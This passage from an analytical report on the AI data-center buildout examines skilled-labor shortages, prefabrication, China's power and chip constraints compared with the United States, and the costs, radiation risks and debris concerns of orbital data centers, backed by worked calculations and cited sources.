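| Combined-cycle gas plant | Boilermakers, pipe welders, millwrights | Very few boilermakers |
| Reciprocating engines | Electricians, millwrights | Competes with the data halls for electricians |
| Fuel cells | The maker's own installers, some electricians | Nobody has installed gigawatts at one site |
| Solar and batteries | Solar installers, equipment operators, electricians | Very large crews |

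To build a combined-cycle plant, boilermakers assemble the high-pressure parts of the boiler, welders join pipes whose seams must pass X-ray inspection, and millwrights align the turbine shaft to within thousandths of an inch. By 2030, US customers might receive 33 GW of large gas turbines a year. At half a worker per megawatt, those plants would need about 17,500 people at their construction peaks. If a fifth of them were boilermakers, the new plants would employ a third of the trade, while existing power plants and refineries would still need boilermakers for repairs.

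Engines and fuel cells don't need boilermakers. Bloom Energy does most of the installation and maintenance of its fuel cells with staff it trains itself, so its customers have fewer workers to find. Holbrook and colleagues think this makes fuel cells attractive where labor is short.

Solar needs the most people, but many of the jobs are easier to learn. Large US solar projects have employed very roughly one worker per megawatt of panels at the peak of construction. At that rate, the 5 GW of panels for a 90% solar campus would take about 5,000 workers, nearly ten times as many as a gas plant for the same load. Solar installers don't need a long apprenticeship for most tasks. They earned a median of $53,140 in 2025, about $10,000 less than electricians. The inverters, transformers and battery connections still need electricians.

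An off-grid campus also needs few line workers, while a campus waiting for a new transmission line competes for them with other grid projects and storm repairs. About half of line workers work for utilities.

### Testing the estimate of 288,000 missing workers

SemiAnalysis gives the largest estimate of the shortage, 288,000 workers in 2027. Its model converts a state-by-state construction forecast into hours of work for each trade, then compares those hours with the workers who could reach each state. In the model, heavy construction in one state leaves fewer workers for others. SemiAnalysis assumes that labor per gigawatt stays about the same, so its estimate leaves out any labor saved by prefabrication.

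SemiAnalysis hasn't published most of the model's inputs, but its other figures allow a rough check. Its data center forecast implies about 30 GW of new US capacity in 2027 and 42 GW in 2028, so crews might build the equivalent of about 36 GW during 2027, midway between the two. If each megawatt takes 12,000 hours of mechanical and electrical work and each worker does 2,000 hours a year, that would take about 215,000 people. If earthworks, buildings and on-site power plants added another 50%, the total would be about 320,000.

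A gap of 288,000 would therefore be nearly the whole workforce needed in 2027, even though many of these people are already building data centers. By the same method, data centers need about 230,000 workers in 2026, so contractors would have to find about 95,000 more in 2027, a third of SemiAnalysis's figure. SemiAnalysis's model may include other kinds of construction or use peak headcounts.

Even 95,000 workers is a lot for one year. If 35% of them were electricians, the country would need about 33,000 more electricians, over four times the yearly growth that federal forecasters expect.

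But the trade has grown faster than that before. FRED's *Employed full time*, a federal data series, shows full-time electricians on payrolls rising from 668,000 in 2004 to 778,000 in 2006, during the housing boom, or by 55,000 a year. Much of the growth may have come from electricians returning to the trade, since it had employed 737,000 in 2000. The series comes from a household survey, so some of the change may be noise.

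### Higher pay, travel and overtime

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that high prices will increase the supply of most data-center equipment, but that labor may become the most acute shortage because companies can't manufacture workers. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* also treats skilled labor as a binding constraint. It notes that Google gave $10 million in 2025 to train electricians, and that the main electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade. People who start an apprenticeship in 2027 won't finish until 2031 or 2032, though they do about 2,000 hours of paid work a year while they train.

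A simpler solution for an AI company with one urgent campus is to pay more. With overtime and site premiums, a data-center electrician costs about $63 an hour, according to Bontigui and colleagues. If every trade cost that much, the 12 million hours of labor for a gigawatt would cost about $760 million. Doubling everyone's pay would add another $760 million, as much as an AI company could lose from an 18-day delay. Crusoe raised wages by 30% to bring workers to Abilene.

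Higher pay works less well when every company offers it, because it moves electricians between projects much faster than it adds new electricians. ThinkSet, published by the consulting firm BRG, reports that hospitals, factories, highways and water systems draw on the same workers and will face higher costs or longer waits. It also reports that legal claims over data-center delays are becoming more common, and that large, inexperienced crews raise safety risks. Longer hours get more work from the existing workforce, but tired crews work more slowly and make more mistakes.

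National wage data show little sign of a shortage so far. The median electrician's pay rose 1.3% between May 2024 and May 2025, compared with 3.0% for both line workers and all workers. These figures leave out overtime, and new apprentices pull the median down, so large raises at a few sites could be missed. The figures also predate the construction boom of 2026. The data-center developer QTS estimates that pressure on labor has raised its industry's construction costs per megawatt by 20 to 30%.

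Knuhtsen and colleagues barely changed their 2026 forecasts for the big cloud companies over six months, so a lack of workers probably wasn't delaying their projects much. But SemiAnalysis doesn't expect the shortage of electricians to appear until 2027, with Texas and Ohio among the worst affected.

### Moving the work into factories

Prefabrication moves the repetitive parts of construction indoors. To build a power module, for example, factory workers bolt switchgear, batteries and converters to a steel base, wire them together, enclose them and run the unit at its rated load. A truck takes it to the site, where a crane sets it on a foundation and a small crew connects the cables at each end. The factory can build the module while crews at the site are still pouring concrete. Factory workers can do much of the wiring without an electrician's license, and they need far less training because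 they repeat a few tasks.

Bontigui and colleagues estimate that moving the mechanical and electrical work into factories cuts on-site labor by about 63%, from 12,000 to 4,500 hours per megawatt, and licensed-electrician hours by about 85%. Both figures come from a model of one 50 MW hall, not from measurements at finished sites. The 63% covers only the work inside the halls. If that work accounts for two-thirds of all labor hours on a campus, total hours fall by about 42%. Many builders already use some preassembled equipment, so they would save less.

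The closest thing to field evidence comes from Amazon's Project Houdini, which builds sections of data halls in factories in Houston, Salt Lake City and Topeka. Each section can save more than 50,000 on-site electrician hours and cuts the time needed to prepare a hall for servers from as much as 15 weeks to two or three. These savings are consistent with a very large reduction in on-site labor, but we can't calculate a percentage without knowing how many megawatts each section serves.

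If the model is right, prefabrication could offset most of the growth in demand for labor. Fitting out 84 GW in 2030 would take about 500,000 workers by conventional methods. With full prefabrication, it would take 190,000 on site, fewer than the 215,000 that 36 GW would need in 2027. The factories would need workers too, but they could recruit in other towns and train people faster. But full adoption is a long way off. SemiAnalysis expects modular construction to reach a little over 30% of operating capacity by the end of 2028, including sites that prefabricate only a few parts.

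In the same model, full prefabrication reduces construction time less than it reduces labor, shortening the schedule by about 36%, to 12 to 18 months. Crews still have to prepare the ground, and final testing has to happen on site because the grid connection, generators and batteries first come together there. Testing takes three to eight months. Much of the delay comes from checking that every sensor and control is wired and labeled correctly. A campus can have hundreds of power distribution units, each with dozens or hundreds of sensors and controls. Some operators now do a first round of checks in the factory.

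Prefabrication has its own bottlenecks. Vertiv, a large supplier, takes over 12 months to deliver its modules. Buyers have to settle the design early, and a late change can add about eight weeks. Loads wider than about 16 feet may need a bridge review of one to three weeks in each state they cross.

Quality is the most disputed part. Suppliers say over 95% of factory checks pass the first time, compared with 60 to 70% on site. But some operators and contractors told SemiAnalysis that modules had been unreliable, and sending a crew to fix them can use up all the time saved. A buyer should ask for failure records from sites already running, and test one module at full load before ordering hundreds.

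### Robots on solar and electrical sites

Robots are better suited to solar farms than to data halls, because solar workers repeat the same few movements over miles of open ground. In 2024 the power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts panels onto their frames. AES said it could do the job in half the time and at half the cost, and planned to install 100 MW with it by 2025. That is about 0.2% of the solar capacity the United States added that year. Other companies sell machines that drive the frames' steel posts into the ground with little human help.

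Placing panels faster has a smaller effect on a whole project than these claims suggest, because crews still have to assemble frames, dig trenches, connect cables and fix panels that don't fit. If placing panels takes a third of the labor, doing it twice as fast saves only a sixth of the total.

In on-site electrical work, robots mostly mark layouts on floors and drill ceiling holes for the hangers that hold cable trays. These jobs take up a small part of an electrician's day. Pulling heavy cable through crowded spaces, connecting it and tracing faults are still largely manual. For now, moving work into factories can therefore save far more electrician hours than robots can.

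## Building in China compared with the United States

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, about ten times what the United States usually adds in a year. It also builds power plants and lines much faster, and its factories make most of the world's solar panels and batteries. But Chinese AI companies are short of chips, so they can't yet use much of this electricity for AI. This weakens the argument, made by some Americans, that China will win any race to scale up AI because it adds so much generating capacity.

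### What each country added

| GW added | China 2024 | China 2025 | China, Jan–Sept 2026 | US 2024 | US 2025 | US, Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 277 | 315 | 108 | 31 | 27 | 11 |
| Wind | 80 | 119 | 62 | 5 | 6 | Not given |
| Coal, gas, nuclear, hydro and other | 72 | 109 | 80 | 2 | 5 | 3 (fossil only) |
| Total without batteries | 429 | 543 | 250 | 38 | 38 | Not given |
| Batteries | 42 | 62 | 31 | 10 | 15 | 8 |

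China's 2025 figures are official data reported in Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026) and pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The 2026 total comes from the China Electricity Council, an industry body, and is reported in 林's *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (2026). Most of the US figures come from the federal Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) and, for 2026, from Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026*.

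The usual total for US capacity added in 2025, 53 GW, includes 15 GW of batteries, which China counts separately. It also leaves out about 6 GW of small-scale solar (North American Clean Energy), which China includes. By China's definition, the United States added about 44 GW, a twelfth of China's total. (The 43 GW of US solar mentioned earlier measures the panels' direct-current output, which is higher than what reaches the grid.) Electrek (2026) reported that US fossil and nuclear capacity grew by only 0.8 GW, net of plant closures.

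Construction in China has slowed since then. Solar developers rushed to finish projects before June 2025, when the government stopped guaranteeing prices for new ones. The council expects China to add just over 350 GW of generating capacity in 2026, about a third less than in 2025, according to 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026).

US developers planned to add a record 86 GW of capacity in 2026, including batteries, but finished only about 22 GW of solar, batteries and fossil plants in the first half. Reaching 86 GW now looks unlikely, even though many projects open in December. Developers are also planning more gas plants, which would generate an amount of electricity comparable to that from planned wind and solar, according to Taylor and Reolfi (2026) in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*.

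### How much energy the new plants produce

Chinese solar panels and wind turbines produce less per gigawatt than American ones, partly because many stand in less sunny or windy places and partly because the grid can't always take their output. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). To estimate yearly energy, multiply capacity by 8,760 hours and by the capacity factor. For Chinese solar:

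315 GW × 8,760 hours × 13% ≈ 360 TWh

The capacity factors below are approximate, and the US solar figure includes small systems.

| 2025 additions | China, capacity factor | China, TWh a year | US, capacity factor | US, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 13% | 360 | 23% | 67 |
| Wind | 23% | 240 | 35% | 18 |
| Coal and gas | 48% | 390 | 40% | 18 |
| Hydro, nuclear and other | 25% | 35 | — | 0 |
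| Total | | 1,025 | | 103 |

The ratio is again about ten to one, but this overstates what China gained, because new coal plants mostly generate power that older ones would otherwise have generated. China's National Energy Administration (国家能源局, 2026) reported that coal generation fell from a year earlier by 4.0% in July 2026, 4.6% in August and 1.9% in September. Excluding coal and gas, China's 2025 additions produce about 635 TWh a year and US additions about 85 TWh. The new coal plants still add accredited capacity for winter evenings.

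China's own demand absorbs most of the new supply. The council expects the country to use about 10,800 TWh in 2026, 4 to 4.5% more than in 2025. That increase of 415 to 465 TWh would use about two-thirds to three-quarters of the 635 TWh of new supply. The remaining 170 to 220 TWh could supply a constant load of 19 to 25 GW. US demand has recently grown by about 2% a year, or roughly 90 TWh, which absorbs nearly all new US supply.

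Data centers account for little of the growth in China's electricity demand so far. Internet data services used 89 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, according to 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). That was 41% more than a year earlier, and the increase made up about 8% of the growth in national demand.

### Why Chinese projects finish sooner

The times below run from the start of construction to operation.

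| Project | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Large coal plant | Typically 2–3 years | Prairie State, 1.6 GW: 5 years, to 2012 |
| First reactors of the AP1000 design | Sanmen 1: 9.4 years, to 2018 | Vogtle 3: 10.4 years, to 2023 |
| Reactor of a repeated domestic design | Zhangzhou 1: 5.2 years, to 2025 | None |
| Large solar plant | Hainan, Qinghai, 2.2 GW: about 10 months, to 2020 | Gemini, 690 MW plus batteries: about 2 years, to 2024 |
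| Long-distance direct-current line | Longdong–Shandong, 8 GW over 915 km: 26 months, to 2025 | SunZia, 3 GW over 885 km: about 2.5 years, to 2026 |

The Sanmen nuclear plant in China and the Vogtle plant in Georgia used the same American reactor design, and China's first reactor of that design took almost as long to build as Georgia's. China became much faster by repeatedly building domestic designs. Its coal plants also use a few standard unit sizes, so manufacturers already know how to make the boilers and turbines. Chinese crews keep their skills by moving from one site to the next, while the United States hasn't opened a large coal plant since 2013.

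Most of the difference in how long power lines take comes before construction. In the United States, SunZia's developers spent about 15 years on planning and permits. In China, the central government chooses the main lines, state-owned grid companies build them, and local governments obtain the land. Residents are much less able to block a route there than in the United States.

China now has 25 ultra-high-voltage direct-current lines, which operate at 800,000 volts or more, and the United States has none. *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (王, 2026), a state news agency report, puts their capacity at over 340 GW. That figure probably includes other lines, because 25 such lines would usually carry 200 to 300 GW in total, or 8 to 12 GW each. Chinese grid companies invested more than 600 billion yuan (about $85 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. State banks lend to them at low interest rates, and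 they can accept low returns for years.

China often builds power plants before there are customers for their electricity. By the end of October 2026, its generating capacity was 10.9% higher than a year earlier, while demand over the first ten months of the year was up only 3.7%. The average plant ran for 214 fewer hours, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Part of that drop reflects the growing share of solar, which runs for fewer hours than coal. Still, a private American investor would hesitate to pay for so many underused plants, but the spare capacity helps a data center that needs power quickly.

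Chinese officials are also trying to connect wind and solar farms directly to data centers. By September 2026, 24 provinces had published rules for dedicated power lines between renewable plants and their customers, and local governments had approved 12 such projects for computing.

### What Chinese factories could supply

China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. Its factories produced 588 GW in 2024 and exported about 239 GW, though they had the capacity to make more than 1,000 GW a year. China also makes over three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion battery cells, and it exported about $61 billion of lithium batteries in 2024. By September 2026, it had 167 GW of batteries and other new types of storage, compared with 55.7 GW of large batteries in the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026).

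China also has about 60% of the world's capacity to make transformers, by common industry estimates. Its transformer exports rose by more than a third in 2025, to about $9 billion. Chinese makers often quote delivery times of around a year, while an ordinary US buyer can expect to wait two to four years for a large unit.

Heavy-duty gas turbines are a weak point for China. Chinese companies have long built large models with technology and hot-section parts from foreign partners. The equipment maker Dongfang Electric put its own 50 MW turbine into commercial service in 2023, and a state-led project first fired a 300 MW model in 2024. The smaller turbine could suit a data center, but China can't yet shorten the worldwide queue for large ones. It also needs them less, because coal provides most of its power on winter nights.

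### What American barriers keep out

The United States has had duties on Chinese solar cells since 2012, and in 2025 it imposed steep duties on cells from four Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies had built factories. A separate law blocks goods linked to Xinjiang, a major source of solar-grade silicon, unless the importer can show that they were made without forced labor. Chinese grid batteries face a 25% tariff on top of other duties that have changed repeatedly.

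Security rules affect batteries and grid equipment more. Starting in October 2027, the Pentagon cannot buy batteries from six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD, the two largest makers. In 2025, US experts reportedly found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters that could let an outsider switch the inverters off. Transformers have fewer electronics, but attackers could still target their monitoring systems and tap changers. In 2019, US officials diverted a large Chinese transformer to a national laboratory for inspection and never published their findings.

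Lifting the barriers would help solar campuses most, and battery supply would limit how fast they could be built. China added nearly 200 GWh of storage in the year to September 2026, judging from the official growth rate and average duration. If growth in Chinese output gave American buyers an extra 100 to 150 GWh a year within two years, that would be enough, at 16 GWh per gigawatt, for 6 to 9 GW of data centers that get 90% of their energy from solar. They would need 30 to 45 GW of panels, which Chinese factories could easily make. At world prices, each gigawatt of supply would cost about $8.3 billion instead of $11.5 billion, although tariffs account for only part of that difference.

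Chinese transformers could add a similar amount. If a tenth of the 84 GW of US data centers forecast for 2030 would otherwise be waiting only for transformers, importing them could bring about 8 GW online. The combined gain in 2030 would then be around 14 to 17 GW, or about a sixth to a fifth of the forecast. But if China saw the buildout as part of a contest over AI, it would have good reason to refuse to sell the equipment or to demand chips in return.

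### What Horinger shows about the chip limit

Electricity does not seem to determine who leads in AI. If it did, China's best data centers should be at least as large as America's. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world.

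They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and calculated how much heat these could remove, which gives the power that the chips can draw. They inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips start working four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together do as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

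Horinger is smaller than Colossus 2 and also gets less computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its IT power at 170 MW, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2:

5.6 times the power × 2.5 times the computing per megawatt ≈ 14 times the computing

A bigger grid connection wouldn't fix this, because Huawei doesn't have enough chips to fill many such sites. By the end of March 2026, it had sold an estimated 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips, which together have less computing capacity than Colossus 2. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, they would need only about 2.3 GW of IT power, a small part of the margin China gained from one year's additions.

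Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. The fastest American builders take about as long to go from empty land to operation. Chinese power companies may build much faster than American ones, but this site is not evidence that Chinese AI data centers are built faster too.

The next Chinese projects won't close the gap soon. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at its own site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for the next building at Horinger implies that each 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100, which would give DeepSeek's cluster about as much computing power as Horinger has today. Epoch AI found only two Chinese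 sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though its search could have missed others.

US export controls are the main reason China lags in AI chips. They keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China and restrict high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine. Together, these estimates imply that Huawei's yearly output of computing power would rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to 1%. CFR assumes that Huawei makes far more chips, but still estimates its output at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese chips also have buggy, poorly documented software, which Epoch AI considers a second obstacle.

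### If China had enough chips

China's electricity would matter much more if China could buy or make enough chips. Importing them would be quickest. CFR warns that large exports of Nvidia's H200 could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centers. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.1 million of these chips and roughly 1.6 GW of power, including cooling. An American developer who applied for a new grid connection of that size could wait three to five years, while a Chinese developer might need little more than a power line from a region with spare supply.

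Cheap, plentiful power would also make the inefficiency of Huawei's chips less of a problem. A site with Horinger's chips would need about 2.5 GW to match the computing that Colossus 2 gets from one gigawatt of IT power. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 1.5 GW would cost around $800 million a year, which is small compared with what a gigawatt of AI computing can earn. Making the chips would be harder than supplying the power, since such a site would need about 1.7 million of them.

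Chinese planners expect electricity use by computing of all kinds to grow by over 100 TWh a year through 2030, which requires about 11 GW of additional constant supply each year, and to reach 800 TWh in 2030. China could build that much generation without straining its factories or crews. If a takeoff came before 2029 and the export controls held, most of that power would probably go to ordinary computing or other customers. But Huawei plans its first AI chip with vertically stacked logic for 2030, and this design could narrow Nvidia's lead per chip. If it works and Chinese memory production keeps growing, a later takeoff could leave US companies waiting for turbines and grid connections while their Chinese competitors plug in new chips as fast as the factories can make them.

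## Putting data centers in orbit

A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time, so a data center there would need no gas, no grid connection and no batteries for the night. SpaceX, Google and several startups are developing the idea, and the first AI chips are already in orbit. But US authorities have so far cleared only enough launches of SpaceX's new Starship rocket to carry about 1 GW of computing a year, so orbit is unlikely to supply much power for AI before 2030.

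### The case for orbit

Most proposals use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. The satellite passes near both poles, and the pull of Earth's equatorial bulge turns the orbit just fast enough to keep it facing the Sun all year. The panels stay in sunlight except during short eclipses in one season.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper, estimates that a solar panel in orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one at middle latitudes on Earth. The advantage over a solar-powered campus is even larger, because the campus needs extra panels for winter. Supplying a constant gigawatt in West Texas through a bad winter week takes about 9.5 GW of panels and 32 GWh of batteries. In orbit, it would take about 0.7 GW of panels, rated the same way.

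Supporters also expect orbital data centers to be faster to build. The satellites can be identical, so a factory can mass-produce them, and there is no land to buy or pipeline to wait for. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, argues that this would let it switch on new chips sooner than its competitors.

### Plans and tests so far

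SpaceX has the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US satellites, to approve up to a million orbital data centers. The FCC agreed on November 25 but requires only one satellite by November 2033, according to Canales (2026), in *Starmind*. SpaceX hopes to start launching the data centers as early as 2028. Its first design, AI1, would provide 120 kW of steady power for computing, about enough for one rack, and measure 70 meters across, according to TechSpot (2026). Nvidia is preparing a computer with 72 of its Rubin processors for a SpaceX launch in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026).

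Google's research program Project Suncatcher put a refrigerator-sized satellite with four of the company's AI chips into orbit on October 1, 2026. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure, Google taking the data* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the satellite can't shed heat fast enough to run the chips constantly, so Google runs them for 15 minutes at a time and then lets them cool. Later that month, Google received its first AI response from the satellite, according to *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026).

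The startup Starcloud put an AI chip in orbit before its competitors did. It launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used it to run a language model and do some training, The Next Web reported. *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026) reports that Starcloud has proposed 88,000 satellites with 20 GW of computing. But Starcloud depends on rockets from SpaceX, a competitor, and Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, expects launches to be hard to book once SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 in 2028. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has proposed 51,600 satellites.

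These tests show that modern AI chips can survive a launch and work in orbit, at least for a while. Nobody has yet cooled a full rack there.

### The size and weight of a gigawatt

Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. If the solar cells convert 22% of it to electricity and cover 90% of the array, a gigawatt needs:

1,000,000,000 W ÷ (1,361 × 0.22 × 0.9) ≈ 3.7 million m² = 3.7 km²

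Space is cold, but there is no air or water to carry the chips' heat away, so the satellites have to radiate nearly all of that power. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface radiates, which rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A good radiator at 300 kelvin (27 °C) gives off:

0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴ ≈ 413 W per m² on each side

A gigawatt therefore needs about 1.2 km² of radiators that radiate from both sides, before counting the heat they absorb. Even if they stay edge-on to the Sun, they absorb roughly 50 watts per square meter on each side from Earth's infrared glow, which raises the area to about 1.4 km². Running the radiators at 350 kelvin (77 °C) reduces the area to 0.65 km², again before counting absorbed heat, but the chips have to be even hotter.

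The areas are large but not absurd, and they would be spread over thousands of satellites. Weight is the harder problem. The table assumes that each Starship carries 100 tonnes, the design capacity of the current version.

| Basis | Kilograms per kW | Mass of 1 GW | Starship launches | Launch cost at $1,000/kg | Launch cost at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's long-term goal | 10 | 10,000 tonnes | 100 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
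| AI1 design | 14 | 14,300 tonnes | 143 | $14 billion | $3 billion |
| Starlink V2 Mini, an internet satellite | 21 | 20,500 tonnes | 205 | $21 billion | $4 billion |
| Heavier independent estimate | 40 | 40,000 tonnes | 400 | $40 billion | $8 billion |

*Orbital Data Centers* (2026) projects a mass of tens of kilograms per kilowatt, and the last row follows from its figures. SpaceX's numbers look optimistic because AI1 would have to weigh 30% less per kilowatt than a Starlink satellite while also carrying a server rack and much larger radiators.

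New designs might save weight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes putting chips, solar cells and radiators in the same panels, so that heat and power travel only short distances. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching the computers and panels along a tether instead of to a heavy frame.

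### The launch price that would make orbit competitive

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues spread the cost of launching a Starlink satellite over its power output and five-year life. Launch alone costs about $14,700 per kilowatt per year at $3,600 per kilogram, their estimate of the current Falcon 9 price, and would cost $810 at $200 per kilogram. US data centers pay $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity, so the researchers conclude that launch at $200 per kilogram would cost roughly as much as power on the ground.

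They think SpaceX could reach that price by about 2035. Its prices have fallen around 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. To reach $200 on that trend, SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes, which would take about 180 flights a year of a future Starship that carries 200 tonnes.

The comparison leaves out two large costs, building the satellites and building the data center they would replace. Including both gives:

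break-even launch price = what the ground option costs over the satellite's life, per kW ÷ kilograms per kW − cost of building the satellite, per kg

Suppose a data center on the ground costs $2,500 per kilowatt per year, excluding chips. That covers gas plus a building and power plant that cost $20,000 per kilowatt, paid off over 15 years at 7% interest. At the same interest rate, a satellite that lasts five years could cost up to $10,250 per kilowatt to build and launch, excluding chips, without being more expensive than the ground. The base case below assumes that the satellite weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt and, unrealistically, that it costs nothing to build.

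| Change from the base case | Break-even launch price per kg |
|---|---|
| None | $510 |
| 10 kg per kW | $1,030 |
| 40 kg per kW | $260 |
| Satellite lasts 3 years | $330 |
| Satellite lasts 10 years | $880 |
| Orbit replaces only cheap electricity, at $570 a year | $120 |
| Satellite costs $500 per kg to build | $10 |
| Satellite costs $1,000 per kg to build | None is low enough |

The cost of building the satellite matters most. Outside estimates put Starlink satellites, which SpaceX already makes in large numbers, at around $1,000 per kilogram or more. At that cost, data centers in orbit would be more expensive than those on the ground even if launches were free, unless the satellites became much lighter. Reducing weight cuts the cost of both building and launching. At SpaceX's goal of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching together could cost up to $1,030 per kilogram before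 orbit became more expensive than the ground.

*Orbital Data Centers* also counts launch and construction together and reaches a similar conclusion. Orbital data centers could compete for ordinary customers only if the satellites were light, long-lived, heavily used, and very cheap to build and launch. Each extra $1,000 per kilowatt spent on operations or on links to the ground lowers the affordable cost of building and launching by about $25 per kilogram. The study finds better prospects for processing data that satellites collect, which avoids sending all of it to Earth. Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which put orbital computing at about one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground.

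Space looks very unlikely to become the cheapest place for AI as soon as SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has predicted. He said in January 2026 that it would happen within two or three years, but SpaceX warns in its own filing that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability."

Still, an AI company in a hurry might pay more. If building and launching each cost $1,000 per kilogram, a gigawatt in orbit at Starlink's weight per watt would cost about $41 billion before chips, roughly twice as much as on the ground. Delaying a gigawatt by a year could cost $15 billion, so the extra $21 billion would be worth paying if building in orbit were about 17 months faster.

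### Radiation, repairs and links

Above most of the atmosphere, fast particles from the Sun and deep space slowly damage chips and can flip bits in them. Google tested its Trillium chip in a proton beam. Behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, the chip would receive about 750 rads over five years in orbit. Its memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rads, and no chip failed permanently from accumulated radiation at doses of up to 15,000 rads. Slow damage therefore doesn't look like a serious obstacle.

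Bit flips are a bigger concern, because they can produce a wrong answer without warning. Google measured one such error for about every 17 rads, or roughly nine per chip per year in orbit. For a chip that answers one query a second, that is about one bad answer in three million, which most customers could accept. But a training run on 10,000 chips would have a silent error about every six minutes. Software can catch many of these, though Google says the effect on training needs more study.

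Technicians can't replace a failed chip in orbit. SpaceX plans to test hardware thoroughly on the ground, where many early failures will show up, and to move work away from satellites that fail later. Google suggests launching spares. If 5% of chips failed each year, a satellite would have 77% of them left after five years, and the owner would have to launch about 13% more chips to average full capacity over that time, which is a real but tolerable cost.

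Links between satellites matter mainly for training. Google wants about 10 terabits per second per link, at least 100 times what today's commercial laser links provide. Light spreads out as it travels, so Google would fly the satellites close together. In its example, 81 satellites stay within a kilometer of the cluster's center, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. A laboratory test reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction over a short distance.

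Even if the links work, 81 satellites the size of AI1 would provide less than 10 MW. A gigawatt training run would need more than 8,000 of them working together. A trained model that fits on one rack needs only one satellite, so satellites could serve customers long before they could handle the largest training runs.

### Debris and short lives

A million satellites would be about 100 times as many as SpaceX operates now. Amazon, Viasat and an astronomers' society asked the FCC to refuse the license. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) replies that the system would fill only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 km up, and that just one of the company's satellites now in orbit is inactive.

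The safety record is a better argument than the small share of space that satellites fill, because objects in crossing orbits meet at several kilometers per second, and one collision can scatter fragments across many other orbits. Even if only 1% of a million satellites failed in place, 10,000 would be drifting out of control. Air drag pulls a dead satellite down from 600 km within years or decades, but can take centuries to do so from 1,000 km.

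Canales, who used to work for Viasat, reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only below 600 km, while the sample layout SpaceX gave the agency in March puts nearly every satellite between 686 and 1,002 km. About half the satellites in that layout would also fly in orbits tilted by only 30 degrees, where they would spend up to a third of their time in Earth's shadow. In shadow they would need batteries or have to pause, which would remove much of the advantage of going to space.

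Starlink satellites last about five years. At that lifespan, an operator would have to launch 20 GW a year to keep 100 GW in orbit. Supporters say that AI chips are outdated by then anyway, and that frequent replacement keeps the fleet modern. But the solar panels and radiators burn up with the old chips, whereas an owner on the ground can put new chips into the same building and keep the same power supply for decades. Scientists also worry about what so many burning satellites would do to the upper atmosphere. SpaceX says it will expand in phases and measure the effects, but the FCC declined to require an environmental review.

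### How much could fly by 2030?

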